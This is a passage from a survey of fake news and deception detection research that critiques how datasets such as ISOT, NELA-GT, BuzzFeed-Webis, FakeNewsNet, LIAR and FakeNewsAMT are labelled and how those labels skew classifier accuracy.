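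Even for reviews, 90% is probably optimistic. The fake reviews came from paid workers doing a quick task, while the genuine ones came from people who had chosen to post on TripAdvisor more than once. A classifier could have learned some of those differences instead of signs of deception. Ahmed (2017), in *Detecting Opinion Spam and Fake News Using N-gram Analysis and Semantic Similarity*, reports that Mukherjee and colleagues got only 67.8% accuracy when they tried the method on Yelp reviews. They argued that reviews written for a study don't represent the fakes that businesses face.

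### Why reviews are easier to label and harder to check

Ott and colleagues knew that their 400 fake reviews were deceptive because they had commissioned them. Researchers can commission fake news in the same way, but it is easier to infer intent from a false statement in a review than from one in a news article. If someone writes "we stayed here for our anniversary" and did not, they are almost certainly lying, because hardly anyone is honestly mistaken about having stayed in a hotel. Researchers who label this kind of statement false can therefore label it deceptive too. Reporters mostly write about things that happened to other people, and can be sincerely wrong about them.

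A review is harder to check than a news article because it reports a private experience. Guo and colleagues count claims about personal experience as uncheckable because nobody can collect the evidence. A hotel may have a record of the booking, but a reader doesn't, and no record shows whether the guest liked the staff. Sharma, Qian and colleagues add in *Combating Fake News* (2018) that reviews express opinions, which have no single truth value. A news article about a court ruling or an election result concerns a public event, with documents and other witnesses, so someone can check it even if the program that flagged it cannot.

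Without outside evidence, fake-review detectors have to rely on a review's wording or the reviewer's behaviour. Star ratings and account histories reveal some kinds of cheating. Ahmed describes a program by Xie and colleagues that looks for sudden bursts of reviews from people who have written only one, together with a sharp change in a shop's average rating. This can expose a campaign without showing which reviews are fake.

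### One method applied to both

Ahmed considers fake reviews and fake news closely related because both involve writing and spreading false information. Ahmed, Issa Traoré and Sherif Saad tested whether a single n-gram method could detect both.

The review corpus was an enlarged version of Ott and colleagues' collection, with 800 truthful and 800 fake reviews. For news, Ahmed used 1,000 Reuters articles and 1,000 articles from websites considered unreliable, all about the 2016 US election and related politics. The program removed common words such as "the", reduced the others to their stems, and represented each text by its n-grams, which are sequences of n words. Ahmed compared sequences of one to four words, two ways of weighting them, four limits on the number of features and six types of classifier. In each of five rounds, Ahmed trained every combination on 80% of the texts and tested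 it on the rest.

A linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features much as logistic regression does, produced the highest accuracy on both corpora. These are its best results for each sequence length, using a weighting that favours words found in few texts:

| Length of word sequence | Reviews | News |
|---|---|---|
| One word | 87% | 92% |
| Two words | 90% | 89% |
| Three words | 80% | 87% |
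| Four words | 77% | 81% |

The best scores, 90% for reviews and 92% for news, are slightly inflated because Ahmed chose the best of 192 combinations for each corpus. But several other combinations came within a few points of them, so the general level of accuracy does not depend on a single combination.

Ahmed trained a separate classifier on each corpus and did not test whether one trained on reviews could recognise fake news, or the reverse. The similar scores therefore show that the same procedure can separate the two collections of text in each corpus, but not that fake reviews and fake news have any wording in common. Ahmed's comparison of parts of speech doesn't settle whether they do, because the text and the figure captions contradict each other about which groups used more verbs and adjectives.

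The labels also differ in meaning, since a fake review in this corpus is one somebody wrote to order, while a fake article is one from a site on a list of unreliable publishers. The method scored higher on news than on reviews, although Ahmed writes that fake news is thought to be much harder to detect. A likely reason is that telling Reuters articles from those of a group of unreliable websites is easier than telling whether an author is lying. The method reached 98% in an earlier trial, where the articles came from different years and covered a wider range of political topics. Its lower score on articles matched by year and topic suggests that some of the earlier success came from differences in what the articles were about.

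### Rumour detection

Zubiaga, Aker and colleagues (2017), in *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, define a rumour as a story that is unverified when people post it. The story may turn out to be true, false or partly true, or it may never be resolved. The false iReport post about Steve Jobs's heart attack was a rumour while it was unverified, and it would have been one even if it had been true. The definition doesn't depend on whether the person who posted a story was lying.

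Zubiaga and colleagues describe a complete system with four parts:

1. Rumour detection takes a stream of posts and labels each one "rumour" or "non-rumour".
2. Rumour tracking takes a known rumour and collects the posts that discuss it.
3. Stance classification labels those posts as supporting, denying, querying or commenting on the rumour.
4. Veracity classification uses the posts, their stances and sometimes outside sources to predict whether the rumour is true.

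The first part differs most from fake news detection because it looks for uncertainty. A program by Zhao and colleagues searches for posts asking questions such as "is this true?" and groups similar posts into candidate rumours. Zubiaga and colleagues object that some rumours never prompt such questions. Their program instead considers earlier posts about an event when deciding whether the latest one is a rumour.

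Other researchers use the same words differently. *Automatic Rumor Detection on Microblogs* (2018) defines a rumour as verified fake information, which excludes true and unverified stories. *Rumor Detection on Social Media* (2019) allows rumours to be true but uses "rumour detection" for deciding whether they are, which is the fourth part above. A high score for "rumour detection" can therefore mean that a program is good at finding either unverified stories or false ones.

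### Stance detection

Stance detection determines the position a text's author takes towards a target, such as a claim or a headline. Hardalov and colleagues use a general definition with three labels, "favour", "against" and "neither", though the labels vary between applications. The task concerns agreement, so an article that endorses a false claim has the same stance as one that endorses a true claim.

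Despite its name, the Fake News Challenge, which attracted 50 teams in 2017, was a stance detection contest. According to *A Retrospective Analysis of the Fake News Challenge Stance Detection Task* (2018), programs received a headline and the text of an article, possibly from a different story, and had to decide whether the article agreed with the headline, disagreed with it, discussed the same topic or was unrelated. The corpus had no labels for truth. Hardalov and colleagues say the purpose was to help fact-checkers gather different arguments about a claim.

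The results also show how overall accuracy can mislead. The entry described in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for the Fake News Challenge stance detection* (2017) classified 88% of the 25,413 test pairs correctly. But 72% of the pairs were unrelated, and these were easy to spot because the headline and article shared few words. Of the 697 articles that disagreed with their headlines, the program recognised only 46, or 6.6%, although these are the articles a fact-checker would most want to see. Later neural networks did much better, and Hardalov and colleagues report that one raised F1 for disagreement from 18% to 58%.

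Stance can still provide indirect evidence about truth. Zubiaga and colleagues describe a study by Mendoza and colleagues of tweets about seven true and seven false rumours. More than 95% of the tweets about the true rumours affirmed them, while 38% of those about the false rumours denied them and another 17% questioned them. But Starbird and colleagues found that after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombings, tweets supporting three false rumours outnumbered those correcting them by 44 to 1, 18 to 1 and 5 to 1. A program that judged these rumours by majority opinion would have labelled all three true.

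## Corpora labelled by publisher

The easiest way to get thousands of labelled articles is to label them by publisher, which avoids having to check each one. Researchers take a list of unreliable websites, download what the sites publish and label all of it fake. They then download a similar amount from a trusted outlet and label all of that genuine. This is a form of distant supervision, which means training a classifier on labels inferred from something other than the item itself.

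### ISOT and the BS Detector collection

Many studies use a corpus called ISOT, named after the Information Security and Object Technology research group at the University of Victoria in Canada. When Ahmed introduced it in 2017, it had 12,600 articles from Reuters and 12,600 from unreliable sites, all about politics and from 2016. The fake half came from an existing dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. That dataset's compiler had taken the articles from sites that PolitiFact was working with Facebook to eliminate.

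The current version of the ISOT corpus has 21,417 Reuters articles and 23,481 from flagged sites, and Kaggle also distributes it as "Fake and Real News". According to *Dac-Fake* (2025), which uses the corpus to train a detector, most of the articles date from 2016 and 2017, and the list of flagged sites came from Wikipedia as well as PolitiFact. All the genuine articles come from Reuters, although the ISOT research lab's website mentions "different legitimate news sites".

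The two halves therefore differ in much more than honesty. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that 99.2% of the genuine articles name Reuters and that the two halves share no subject labels, so a program can sort the corpus perfectly by subject label alone. *Fake News Theories* (2026) points out that the corpus lacks reliable information about which site each article came from, so researchers can't set a harder test by keeping a few of the fake sites out of the training data.

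Descriptions of these corpora can misstate what the labels mean. Murayama describes the fake half of the original corpus as "articles judged to be fake based on Politifact", but PolitiFact had judged the sites rather than the individual articles. Other corpora also reuse the labels. The *WELFake dataset for fake news detection in text data* merges four earlier collections, including the Reuters one, into 72,134 articles marked real or fake.

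The BS Detector collection has no class of genuine news. BS Detector is a browser extension by Daniel Sieradski that looks for links to sites on a hand-compiled list. According to Kaggle's *Getting Real About Fake News*, the collection's compiler gathered 12,999 posts from 244 of these sites over 30 days and gave each post its site's label, such as "bs" or "junksci". Sites without a label also got "bs", so a "bs" label doesn't show whether anyone had categorized the site. The compiler warns users that the labels are not the truth and invites them to add articles from real news sites. Oshikawa and colleagues list the corpus's human annotation as "none" because the extension produced the labels.

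### Satire, hoaxes and propaganda

In *Truth of Varying Shades*, Rashkin, Choi and colleagues (2017) divided unreliable sites into three types. They collected articles from seven sites and compared them with Gigaword, an archive of news stories from agencies and newspapers.

| Type | Source | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Satire | The Onion | 14,170 |
| Satire | The Borowitz Report | 627 |
| Satire | Clickhole | 188 |
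| Hoax | American News | 6,914 |
| Hoax | DC Gazette | 5,133 |
| Propaganda | Natural News | 15,580 |
| Propaganda | Activist Report | 17,869 |
| Trusted | Gigaword | 13,995 |

The types come from a November 2016 article in the magazine *US News & World Report* about fake news sites to avoid. Rashkin and colleagues distinguish them partly by intent, and treat only hoaxes and propaganda as written to mislead readers. These labels are therefore closer to the narrow definition of fake news than "reliable" and "unreliable" are, but they still record a magazine's opinion of a site.

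The corpus also has very few sites per type. The Onion supplies 95% of the satire, and the team trained its classifier on one site of each type plus part of Gigaword. A program can do well on the satire by learning to recognise The Onion. The classifier's F1 was 0.91 on other articles from the training sources but 0.65 on articles from new sources, compared with 0.26 for guessing.

Tacchini, Ballarin and colleagues (2017), in *Some Like it Hoax*, labelled Facebook posts by the page that published them. They took the top 20 scientific pages and the top 20 conspiracy pages from an earlier study's list and found 32 of the 40 still available. They collected all 15,500 public posts on those pages from July to December 2016. They assumed that all 8,923 posts from the 14 conspiracy pages were hoaxes and that none of the 6,577 posts from the 18 scientific pages were.

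Tacchini and colleagues define hoaxes as "intentionally crafted fake information", but someone who runs a conspiracy page may believe what they post. Oshikawa and colleagues warn that a model trained on these posts may learn the characteristics of each publisher instead of those of fake news.

### NELA-GT and the rating lists

NELA-GT is a much larger series of corpora. For the first, *NELA-GT-2018*, Nørregaard, Horne and Adali (2019) downloaded articles from news sites' feeds twice a day and gathered ratings from eight organisations. *NELA-GT-2019* (2020) used ratings from seven. *NELA-GT-2020* (2021) used only those from Media Bias/Fact Check, a US site that rates news outlets. The 2021 release, which Stevens describes in *Training Misinformation Detection Models*, and *NELA-GT-2022*, by Gruppi, Horne and Adali (2022), also used only that site's ratings.

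| Year of articles | Articles | Outlets | Assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (February to November) | 713,534 | 194 | 8 |
| 2019 | 1.12 million | 260 | 7 |
| 2020 | 1,779,127 | 519 | 1 |
| 2021 | About 1.9 million | 367 | 1 |
| 2022 | 1,778,361 | 361 | 1 |

Gruppi and colleagues dropped the other assessors because few of their ratings were available. They encourage researchers to compare labels from several sources where possible. For copyright reasons, they replaced about 7% of the words in longer articles with "@", which makes the articles unpleasant to read as news but leaves most of the text for a classifier.

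The eight assessors in the 2018 corpus measured different things. AllSides and BuzzFeed News rated political leaning, and the Pew Research Center reported which readers trusted an outlet. NewsGuard, a company whose journalists assess websites, awarded up to 100 points across nine criteria, including clear labelling of advertisements and disclosure of ownership. Sites needed 60 points to pass and lost only 22 for repeatedly publishing false content, so a site that did this but met every other criterion would pass with 78. Forty of the 194 outlets had no rating from any assessor, including the sources listed as "BBC UK" and "The Guardian UK".

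Rating lists seem to agree well about the sites they share. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Lin and colleagues for the finding that Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings closely match those of other experts and of crowds. But the lists often cover different sites. *CRED-1* (2026) merges OpenSources, a list of 825 domains, with the Iffy index, a list of 2,040 domains that Media Bias/Fact Check rates low or very low for factual reporting. Only 193 domains, 23% of OpenSources, are on both lists. When the two lists put a domain in different categories, CRED-1 uses the less credible category.

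Part of the mismatch is probably due to age. Nørregaard and colleagues reported in 2019 that OpenSources had gone two years without an update and that many of the sites it listed no longer existed. The Fake News Corpus still uses OpenSources' labels to sort 8,529,090 articles from 647 sources into 12 classes, according to the GitHub page for *a consolidated and cleaned up version of the "opensources.co Fake News dataset"*.

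Two teams could therefore start with the same articles, use different lists and label different articles fake. Agreement between lists is also weaker evidence because some lists include entries taken from others. Iffy+, a broader list related to the Iffy index, combines lists from BuzzFeed, FactCheck.org, PolitiFact, Wikipedia and Media Bias/Fact Check.

### What the label means for one article

A publisher-level "fake" label means that an article came from a site on somebody's list. Torabi Asr and Taboada (2018), in *The Data Challenge in Misinformation Detection*, object that suspicious sites sometimes publish facts and reputable ones sometimes get things wrong. Labelling by publisher turns the first kind of article into "fake" news and the second into "genuine" news. How much this matters depends on whether the label is supposed to represent truth or intent:

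| Article | Publisher label | Right about truth? | Right about intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate weather report on a flagged site | Fake | No | No |
| True facts chosen to mislead, on a flagged site | Fake | No | Yes |
| Honest mistake in a trusted outlet | Genuine | No | Yes |
| Story invented by a reporter at a trusted outlet | Genuine | No | No |

The label is wrong about truth in all four cases but right about intent in two. For predicting deception, the main problem is probably the ordinary, accurate articles on flagged sites, since reporters at trusted outlets presumably don't invent stories very often.

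A BuzzFeed News study gives a rough idea of how much accurate material there might be. During the 2016 US election campaign, its journalists checked articles posted by three right-wing, three left-wing and three mainstream Facebook pages. Torabi Asr and Taboada recovered 1,380 of the articles. The journalists had rated 1,090 of these (79%) mostly true, 170 a mixture of true and false, and 64 mostly false. The other 56 had no factual content.

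These totals include the mainstream pages, which supplied 826 of the 1,627 articles in the version of the data that *FakeNewsNet* describes. Suppose about half of Torabi Asr and Taboada's articles, roughly 690, came from the partisan pages. Even if all 64 mostly false articles were among them, labelling everything from those pages "mostly false" would have been wrong about nine times in ten. If mixtures also counted as false, the label would have been wrong at least two times in three.

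Sites that exist to publish fabrications would surely be rated less accurate than these partisan pages, so the error rate in ISOT may be much lower. The journalists also rated whether articles were true, so some that they rated mostly true may still have been written to mislead. As evidence of errors in trusted outlets, Torabi Asr and Taboada cite a round-up of media corrections from 2017, which shows that such errors happen but doesn't establish how often.

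Mislabelled articles can make a bad detector score higher than a good one. Suppose a corpus labels 10,000 articles from flagged sites as deceptive and 10,000 from trusted outlets as not deceptive, but only 4,000 of the first group and 100 of the second are deceptive. A program that always identifies the type of publisher matches all 20,000 labels and scores 100%, although 6,000 of the articles it calls deceptive are not. A program that always identifies deception matches the labels on 4,000 articles from flagged sites and 9,900 from trusted outlets, so it scores 69.5%.

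Collecting more articles from the same sites doesn't fix the wrong labels. If the errors were random, a classifier with enough data might still learn what deceptive articles have in common. But every article gets its publisher's label, so a site's house style predicts the labels better than deception does.

Torabi Asr and Taboada trained a classifier on Rashkin and colleagues' corpus and tested it on articles that people had checked individually. On the BuzzFeed articles, it most often predicted "hoax", even for articles the journalists had rated mostly true. It did better on 145 articles that Snopes had covered, where it tended to label the false ones "hoax" or "propaganda". They attribute the difference to topic. The BuzzFeed articles were all about the election, whereas the Snopes articles covered many subjects, so the classifier could use what it had learned about which subjects unreliable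 sites favour. It had learned something relevant to truth from the publisher labels, but not enough to separate true from false stories about the same events.

### The case for publisher labels

The main argument for publisher labels is that they save time. Nørregaard and colleagues point out that many learning algorithms need thousands of labelled articles, and experts take so long to check each one that the news is out of date by the time the corpus is ready. A new article from a site that already has a label can be labelled immediately. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* uses Iffy+ to label posts on X because nobody has checked a post's claims when the platform first recommends it. This works only for posts that link to listed sites, and about 2.2% of the records in that study received a low-credibility or high-credibility label.

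Publisher labels also cover articles that fact-checkers would ignore. Fact-checkers concentrate on stories that attract attention, often on social media, but some influential sites get little of their traffic there. Nørregaard and colleagues cite the Drudge Report, a site known for mixing accurate and inaccurate material, which got 83% of its visits directly and only 4% through social media. Publisher labels can also cover propaganda that misleads without making a false claim, as in the invented example about burglaries in Millbrook.

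One argument for labelling articles by publisher is that a publisher's reputation is evidence of intent. One false story may be an honest mistake, but a site that publishes made-up stories every week is probably doing it on purpose. In *Big Data and quality data for fake news and misinformation detection* (2019), Torabi Asr and Taboada quote a definition by Lazer and colleagues under which fake news resembles real news "in form but not in organizational process or intent". The text of a single article may not reveal whether its publisher edits and checks stories. Wikipedia's list of fake news sites also defines them by intent, as sites that "intentionally, but not necessarily solely, publish hoaxes and disinformation".

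The words "not necessarily solely" are the weak point. A site's record is good evidence about its next article, but it only justifies a probability. If 40% of a site's articles are deceptive, an unread article has a 40% chance of being deceptive, and labelling it fake treats that chance as 100%. Many lists also include sites for reasons other than deception. OpenSources, for example, has categories for clickbait, hate speech and junk science, and the author of a junk-science article may be sincere.

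As one compromise, Nørregaard and colleagues suggest leaving articles from doubtful sources unlabelled. A program then learns from the labelled articles and from patterns in the unlabelled ones, which is called semi-supervised learning.

Researchers can instead predict the credibility of the site, since that is what the label records. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) does this with 25,141 articles from 300 sites, of which Media Bias/Fact Check rated 100 low, 100 medium and 100 high in credibility. A language model might succeed by recognising a site and recalling its reputation, so the researchers gave Llama 3.3 the articles from 60 of the sites without the sites' names, and it could not correctly identify the sites.

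## Corpora labelled article by article or written to order

Researchers who don't want to rely on a publisher's reputation can have people check each article or pay people to write fake ones, though both options are more expensive.

### BuzzFeed-Webis

The BuzzFeed News study of Facebook pages, which gave a rough idea of how often publisher labels are wrong, also produced a widely used corpus. Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2018), in *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, archived the articles that the posts linked to and published them with the journalists' ratings.

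The articles come from seven weekdays in September 2016. Of the nine publishers, ABC News, CNN and Politico are mainstream, and the other six are strongly partisan. The journalists used four ratings instead of two because very few fake articles are entirely false, and genuine articles can contain errors.

| Publishers | Mostly true | Mixture of true and false | Mostly false | No factual content | Total |
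|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 806 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 826 |
| Left-wing | 182 | 51 | 15 | 8 | 256 |
| Right-wing | 276 | 153 | 72 | 44 | 545 |
| Total | 1,264 | 212 | 87 | 64 | 1,627 |

To get two classes, Potthast and colleagues counted both "mixture" and "mostly false" articles as fake and dropped articles without factual content. Of the 299 fake articles, 71% are mixtures. The journalists' guidelines allowed "mixture" for an accurate story under a false headline or a report based on unconfirmed information, either of which an honest reporter could produce. Potthast and colleagues concede that a mixture may not be what people mean by fake news, but argue that fake news nearly always contains some truth.

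When each article is checked, a classifier can still use the publisher to predict the label. The six partisan publishers produced 291 of the 299 fakes, so a program that flagged everything from them would have 97% recall and 39% precision. Potthast and colleagues therefore tested their classifiers on articles from publishers that were not in the training data, and found that writing style alone could not separate fake articles from genuine ones.

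### FakeNewsNet

*FakeNewsNet* presents a corpus of 23,196 articles and almost two million tweets that shared them. The political part has 432 fake articles and 624 genuine ones, with labels from PolitiFact. The celebrity part takes its labels from GossipCop, a site that checked entertainment stories and scored them from 0 (fake) to 10 (real).

The researchers counted every GossipCop story with a score below 5 as fake, 5,323 in all. Almost 90% of GossipCop's stories scored below 5, because the site concentrated on exposing false ones. To get enough genuine articles, the researchers downloaded 16,817 from the entertainment site E! Online and assumed that all of them were true. Nearly three-quarters of the articles in FakeNewsNet are therefore labelled by publisher, although people often describe the corpus as fact-checked. A program could do well on the celebrity part by recognising E! Online,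 just as it could on ISOT by recognising Reuters.

Finding the fake articles was also difficult, because GossipCop didn't link to the stories it had checked. The researchers took GossipCop's own headline, such as "Jennifer Aniston NOT Wearing Brad Pitts Engagement Ring, Despite Report", removed the negative words and searched for the rest. The search might find the original story, a copy of it or another site's denial.

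Torabi Asr and Taboada found that automatic matching can be unreliable. They collected the links on Snopes's fact-checking pages and examined a random sample of 312 by hand. Only 145 led to an article that spread the claim in question, while 125 led to background material and 38 to something irrelevant or garbled. FakeNewsNet used a different method, so its error rate may be lower, but its paper doesn't report a similar check.

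### Fake news and satire

Golbeck and colleagues collected 283 fake news articles and 203 satirical ones, all about American politics and posted between January 2016 and October 2017. They took at most five articles from any website, so that a classifier would gain little by learning one site's style. For each fake article they also had to find a reliable source that contradicted it. One story claimed that Twitter had banned Donald Trump, and the rebuttal was a link to his active account. (Twitter did ban him in January 2021, so a rebuttal of this kind needs a date.)

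The team counts a story as fake news only if it was designed to deceive, so its labels are closer to the narrow definition than a fact-checker's verdict is. However, a rebuttal only proves that a story is false, so the researchers had to judge intent themselves. They made this easier by dropping anything that might have been satire. The corpus contains no genuine news, so a program can use it to learn to tell fake news from satire, but not from ordinary reporting.

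### Claims and rumours

Fact-checkers' archives contain far more short claims than full articles. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, used PolitiFact's archive to build LIAR, a corpus of 12,836 statements, mostly from 2007 to 2016. Each has one of six labels: "pants on fire", "false", "barely true", "half true", "mostly true" or "true". This is one entry, partly in summary:

| Field | Entry |
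|---|---|
| Claim | "Newly Elected Republican Senators Sign Pledge to Eliminate Food Stamp Program in 2015." |
| Label | Pants on fire |
| Speaker | Various people on Facebook |
| Reason for the label | The story came from a site that quietly calls itself satirical, and over 115,000 people had shared it |

The statement is false, but the label doesn't show who, if anyone, meant to deceive. The site could claim to be joking, and many people who shared the story presumably believed it.

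LIAR is a poor substitute for a corpus of articles even if the aim is only to predict falsity. Its statements average about 18 words, so they have no named sources, no structure and no headline to compare with the text. Most come from speeches, interviews, advertisements and social media posts, not from news reports. A program trained on LIAR also learns only to judge claims, whereas a newspaper can accurately report a candidate's false claim about the economy without publishing fake news.

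Grieve and Woodfield add in *The Language of Fake News* (2023) that Wang doesn't report whether true and false statements are equally common in each kind of source. If tweets were false more often than press releases, for example, a program could score above chance by recognising tweets.

Two other features of LIAR can mislead its users. PolitiFact separately rates whether politicians have changed their position, and Wang merged these ratings into the truth scale, so "full flop" became "false". A politician who openly changed their mind can therefore appear in LIAR as having said something false. The corpus also gives each speaker's record of earlier ratings, but the totals include the statement being judged. Wang warns users to subtract it, since otherwise the record reveals part of the correct label.

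Many studies reduce the six labels to two. *A Benchmark Study of Machine Learning Models for Online Fake News Detection* (2019) counts the lowest three as fake, which covers 44% of the statements. "Barely true" statements then count as fake and "half true" ones as real, although the two ratings are adjacent on the scale.

PHEME and CREDBANK are corpora of tweets for studying rumours. For PHEME, journalists read widely shared tweets about news events, marked the rumours and grouped them by story, as described in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media* (2015). *ISBC* (2026) uses 5,802 of these tweets, about five events. They include 1,972 rumours, of which 1,008 turned out to be true, 393 turned out to be false and 571 remained unverified. CREDBANK has about 60 million tweets on more than 1,000 events, and 30 crowd workers rated the credibility of each event. According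 to *FakeNewsNet*, CREDBANK is unsuitable for fake news detection because its tweets have no connection to fake news articles.

### Fakes written to order

For *Automatic Detection of Fake News* (2017), Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues commissioned fake stories meant to resemble genuine news as closely as possible. They started with 240 stories from mainstream American websites, 40 each on sport, business, entertainment, politics, technology and education. They checked the stories against other sources and cut each one to an excerpt of about five sentences.

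They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a fake version of each excerpt and its headline. The workers had to keep the original's topic, names and approximate length, avoid anything unrealistic and imitate a journalist's style. Each worker could submit only one story, so 240 different people wrote the 240 fakes. The team called the corpus FakeNewsAMT.

One genuine excerpt reported that Nintendo would launch its Switch console in March for $299. The fake version put the price at $99 for the first two months, limited that offer to 250,000 consoles, and told readers to "rush out and get yours today". Pérez-Rosas and colleagues thought the workers had imitated news style well, but that last line reads like advertising.

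With this method, researchers know that whoever wrote each fake article invented the story, which a fact-checker's verdict can't establish. Each fake also has a genuine counterpart of similar length on the same subject, so a program can't succeed by learning that fake news is about politics or that genuine articles are longer.

The main disadvantage is that nobody was deceived or expected to be. The workers had no public to convince and nothing to lose if caught, and their readers had commissioned the stories. Wang objects to crowdsourced deception in general because a classifier trained on simulated examples may do badly on real ones, as happened when researchers tried Ott and colleagues' method on Yelp reviews.

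Authorship is also a problem, because journalists wrote all the genuine excerpts and paid workers wrote all the fakes. A program that could recognise amateur writing would score 100% without detecting any deception. The researchers could have reduced this by paying other workers to write truthful versions.

For a second corpus, Celebrity, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues collected 100 fake and 100 genuine articles from magazines and gossip sites and checked them against GossipCop and other sources. These fakes had real readers, but the researchers no longer knew what the writers intended. They also had less control over the text, and the genuine articles average 709 words while the fakes average 399.

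Rubin and colleagues took their stories from "Bluff the Listener", a radio quiz segment on the American network NPR in which panellists try to make a contestant believe invented news. The panellists really are trying to fool someone, but the contestant knows that most of the stories are false. Dearden and Baron used April Fools' Day articles from news websites, whose readers get less warning. In both cases the writers want to amuse as well as deceive, so their stories may have more in common with satire than with propaganda.

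### Journalists caught inventing stories

Exposed frauds provide examples of real deception with good evidence of intent. Grieve and Woodfield studied Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who fabricated articles in the early 2000s. The newspaper identified the fabricated articles in its own investigation, and Blair later acknowledged what he had done. Because his genuine and fabricated articles share an author and a publisher, differences between them are less likely to come from education, house style or the type of outlet.

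Smith (2026), in *Lying in Print*, did the same with Stephen Glass, who wrote 41 feature articles for *The New Republic* between 1995 and 1998. Smith kept 12 that investigators had confirmed as wholly or largely invented and 11 that they had verified. Smith left out articles that involved only plagiarism, small errors or selective quotation, and those without reliable outside confirmation either way.

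Even this comparison is unbalanced, because the fabricated articles are on average about 2.6 times as long as the genuine ones. Smith corrected for length when counting words, but longer articles may also differ in other ways, such as how much of a story they tell. More importantly, 12 articles by one man are too few to train a general detector, and anything a program learned from them might be peculiar to Glass. These corpora also contain only frauds that somebody discovered, and better liars may write differently.

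A few recent corpora are attempts to record intent on a larger scale. Velutharambath and colleagues asked writers what they believed, and MALINT and DeceptionDecoded add labels for an author's intent. *Veracity and register in fake news analysis* also defines fake news by intent, and compares fake news with several kinds of genuine news, all about climate change, vaccination and COVID-19.

### Nine requirements for a corpus

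The Western group's *Deception Detection for News* proposed nine requirements for a corpus of fake news, and Hornoiu explains each one. The table applies them to a corpus that journalists checked and one that crowd workers helped to write.

| Requirement | BuzzFeed-Webis | FakeNewsAMT |
|---|---|---|
| Both truthful and deceptive news | Partly: true and false news, but no record of intent | Yes: 240 of each |
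| Digital text | Yes | Yes |
| A way to verify the labels | Mostly: journalists checked each article, usually once | Yes: researchers commissioned the fakes and checked the genuine stories |
| Similar lengths | No: averages of 692 words for mainstream, 423 for left-wing and 397 for right-wing articles | Yes: averages of 139 words for genuine and 132 for fake excerpts |
| Similar genres, topics and authors | Partly: the same news period, but very different publishers | Partly: matched topics, but professional and amateur writers |
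| A set period | Yes: seven weekdays in 2016 | Unclear: no dates given for the genuine stories |
| The same manner of delivery | Partly: all Facebook posts, but some far more sensational | Partly: the same format, but different purposes |
| Practical matters such as copyright, cost and privacy | Mostly: free to download | Mostly: publicly available |
| Attention to language and culture | Limited: English and American, which its authors acknowledge | No: its authors set this requirement aside |

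FakeNewsAMT does better on the requirements about matching texts, although its fakes are less like real fake news. This is because most of the nine requirements are meant to prevent a program from using irrelevant differences, and none explicitly requires the deception to be real. Matching can even remove useful evidence. If people who invent news tend to write shorter articles because they have less to report, a corpus of equally long articles hides that difference.

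Labels are hard to verify. Hornoiu suggests that researchers can rely on news sources with a system of "checks and balances", but this amounts to labelling articles by publisher. Pérez-Rosas and colleagues checked each of their genuine stories and still say they can't be certain that everything in them is true.

### What fact-checkers choose to check

The corpora differ widely in how much of their material is fake. For LIAR, the figure counts the lowest three ratings as false.

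| Corpus | Items | Fake or false | Who decided | Is the intent known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BuzzFeed-Webis | 1,627 articles | 18% | Journalists | No |
| FakeNewsNet, politics | 1,056 articles | 41% | PolitiFact | No |
| FakeNewsNet, celebrities | 22,140 articles | 24% | GossipCop for fakes, publisher for genuine articles | No |
| Golbeck and colleagues | 486 articles | 58% (the rest is satire) | Researchers | Researchers' judgement |
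| LIAR | 12,836 statements | 44% | PolitiFact | No |
| FakeNewsAMT | 480 excerpts | 50% | Researchers' instructions | Yes |
| Celebrity | 200 articles | 50% | Researchers, with gossip-checking sites | No |
| Stephen Glass articles | 23 articles | 52% | Investigators | Yes |

These percentages mostly reflect how researchers collected the items. Fact-checkers look for claims that seem important and doubtful, so their archives contain a much higher proportion of falsehood than the news does. Põldvere, Uddin and Thomas (2023), in *The PolitiFact-Oslo Corpus*, matched PolitiFact's verdicts to the full texts containing the claims, which solves LIAR's problem of isolated statements. But 2,272 of their 2,745 texts are false. Only 393 of the texts are news articles or blog posts, and 351 of those (89%) are false.

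A detector trained on these 393 texts would start from odds of 351 to 42, or about 8.4 to 1, that an article is false. If it then gives an article a 95% chance of being false, or odds of 19 to 1, the article's wording has raised the odds only by a factor of 19 / 8.4, or about 2.3. In a newsroom where 5% of the articles received are false, the starting odds are 1 to 19. Multiplying them by 2.3 gives odds of about 0.12 to 1, or a probability of about 11% that the article is false.

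This correction assumes that true articles in the corpus resemble true articles elsewhere, and they probably don't. Fact-checkers have little reason to check a routine report of a council meeting. One true text in the PolitiFact-Oslo corpus describes a fabric that destroys coronaviruses in under a minute, and begins by saying that it "sounds like science fiction". A program trained on such texts learns to separate false stories from surprising true ones, but its training data contains few of the routine true stories that make up most of the news.

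Grieve and Woodfield point out another bias. Fact-checkers mostly target fringe websites, and researchers then take their genuine news from the mainstream press. A program trained this way learns to treat mainstream articles as genuine, and would probably label Blair's fabricated stories genuine because they appeared in the *New York Times*.

### Whether annotators agree

If two careful people often give the same article different labels, a program can't be expected to match either of them perfectly. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

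κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items the two people agree on, and pₑ is the share they would agree on by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Golbeck and colleagues report 84.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.686, which fits a chance agreement of 50%: (0.843 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.686. This agreement is fairly good, but the reviewers were checking topic, date, falsity and intent together, so the figure doesn't show how well they agreed on intent.

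Wang reports a higher kappa of 0.82 for a sample of LIAR. However, this measures whether the people rechecking the labels agreed with PolitiFact after reading its analysis, and a well-argued analysis is likely to persuade them. Two fact-checkers working independently might agree less often. BuzzFeed-Webis has no similar figure because normally only one journalist reviewed each article. The journalists asked for a second opinion when in doubt, and gave every "mostly false" rating a final check in case the publisher contested it. If a confident journalist wrongly rated an article "mostly true", nobody else would have checked the rating.

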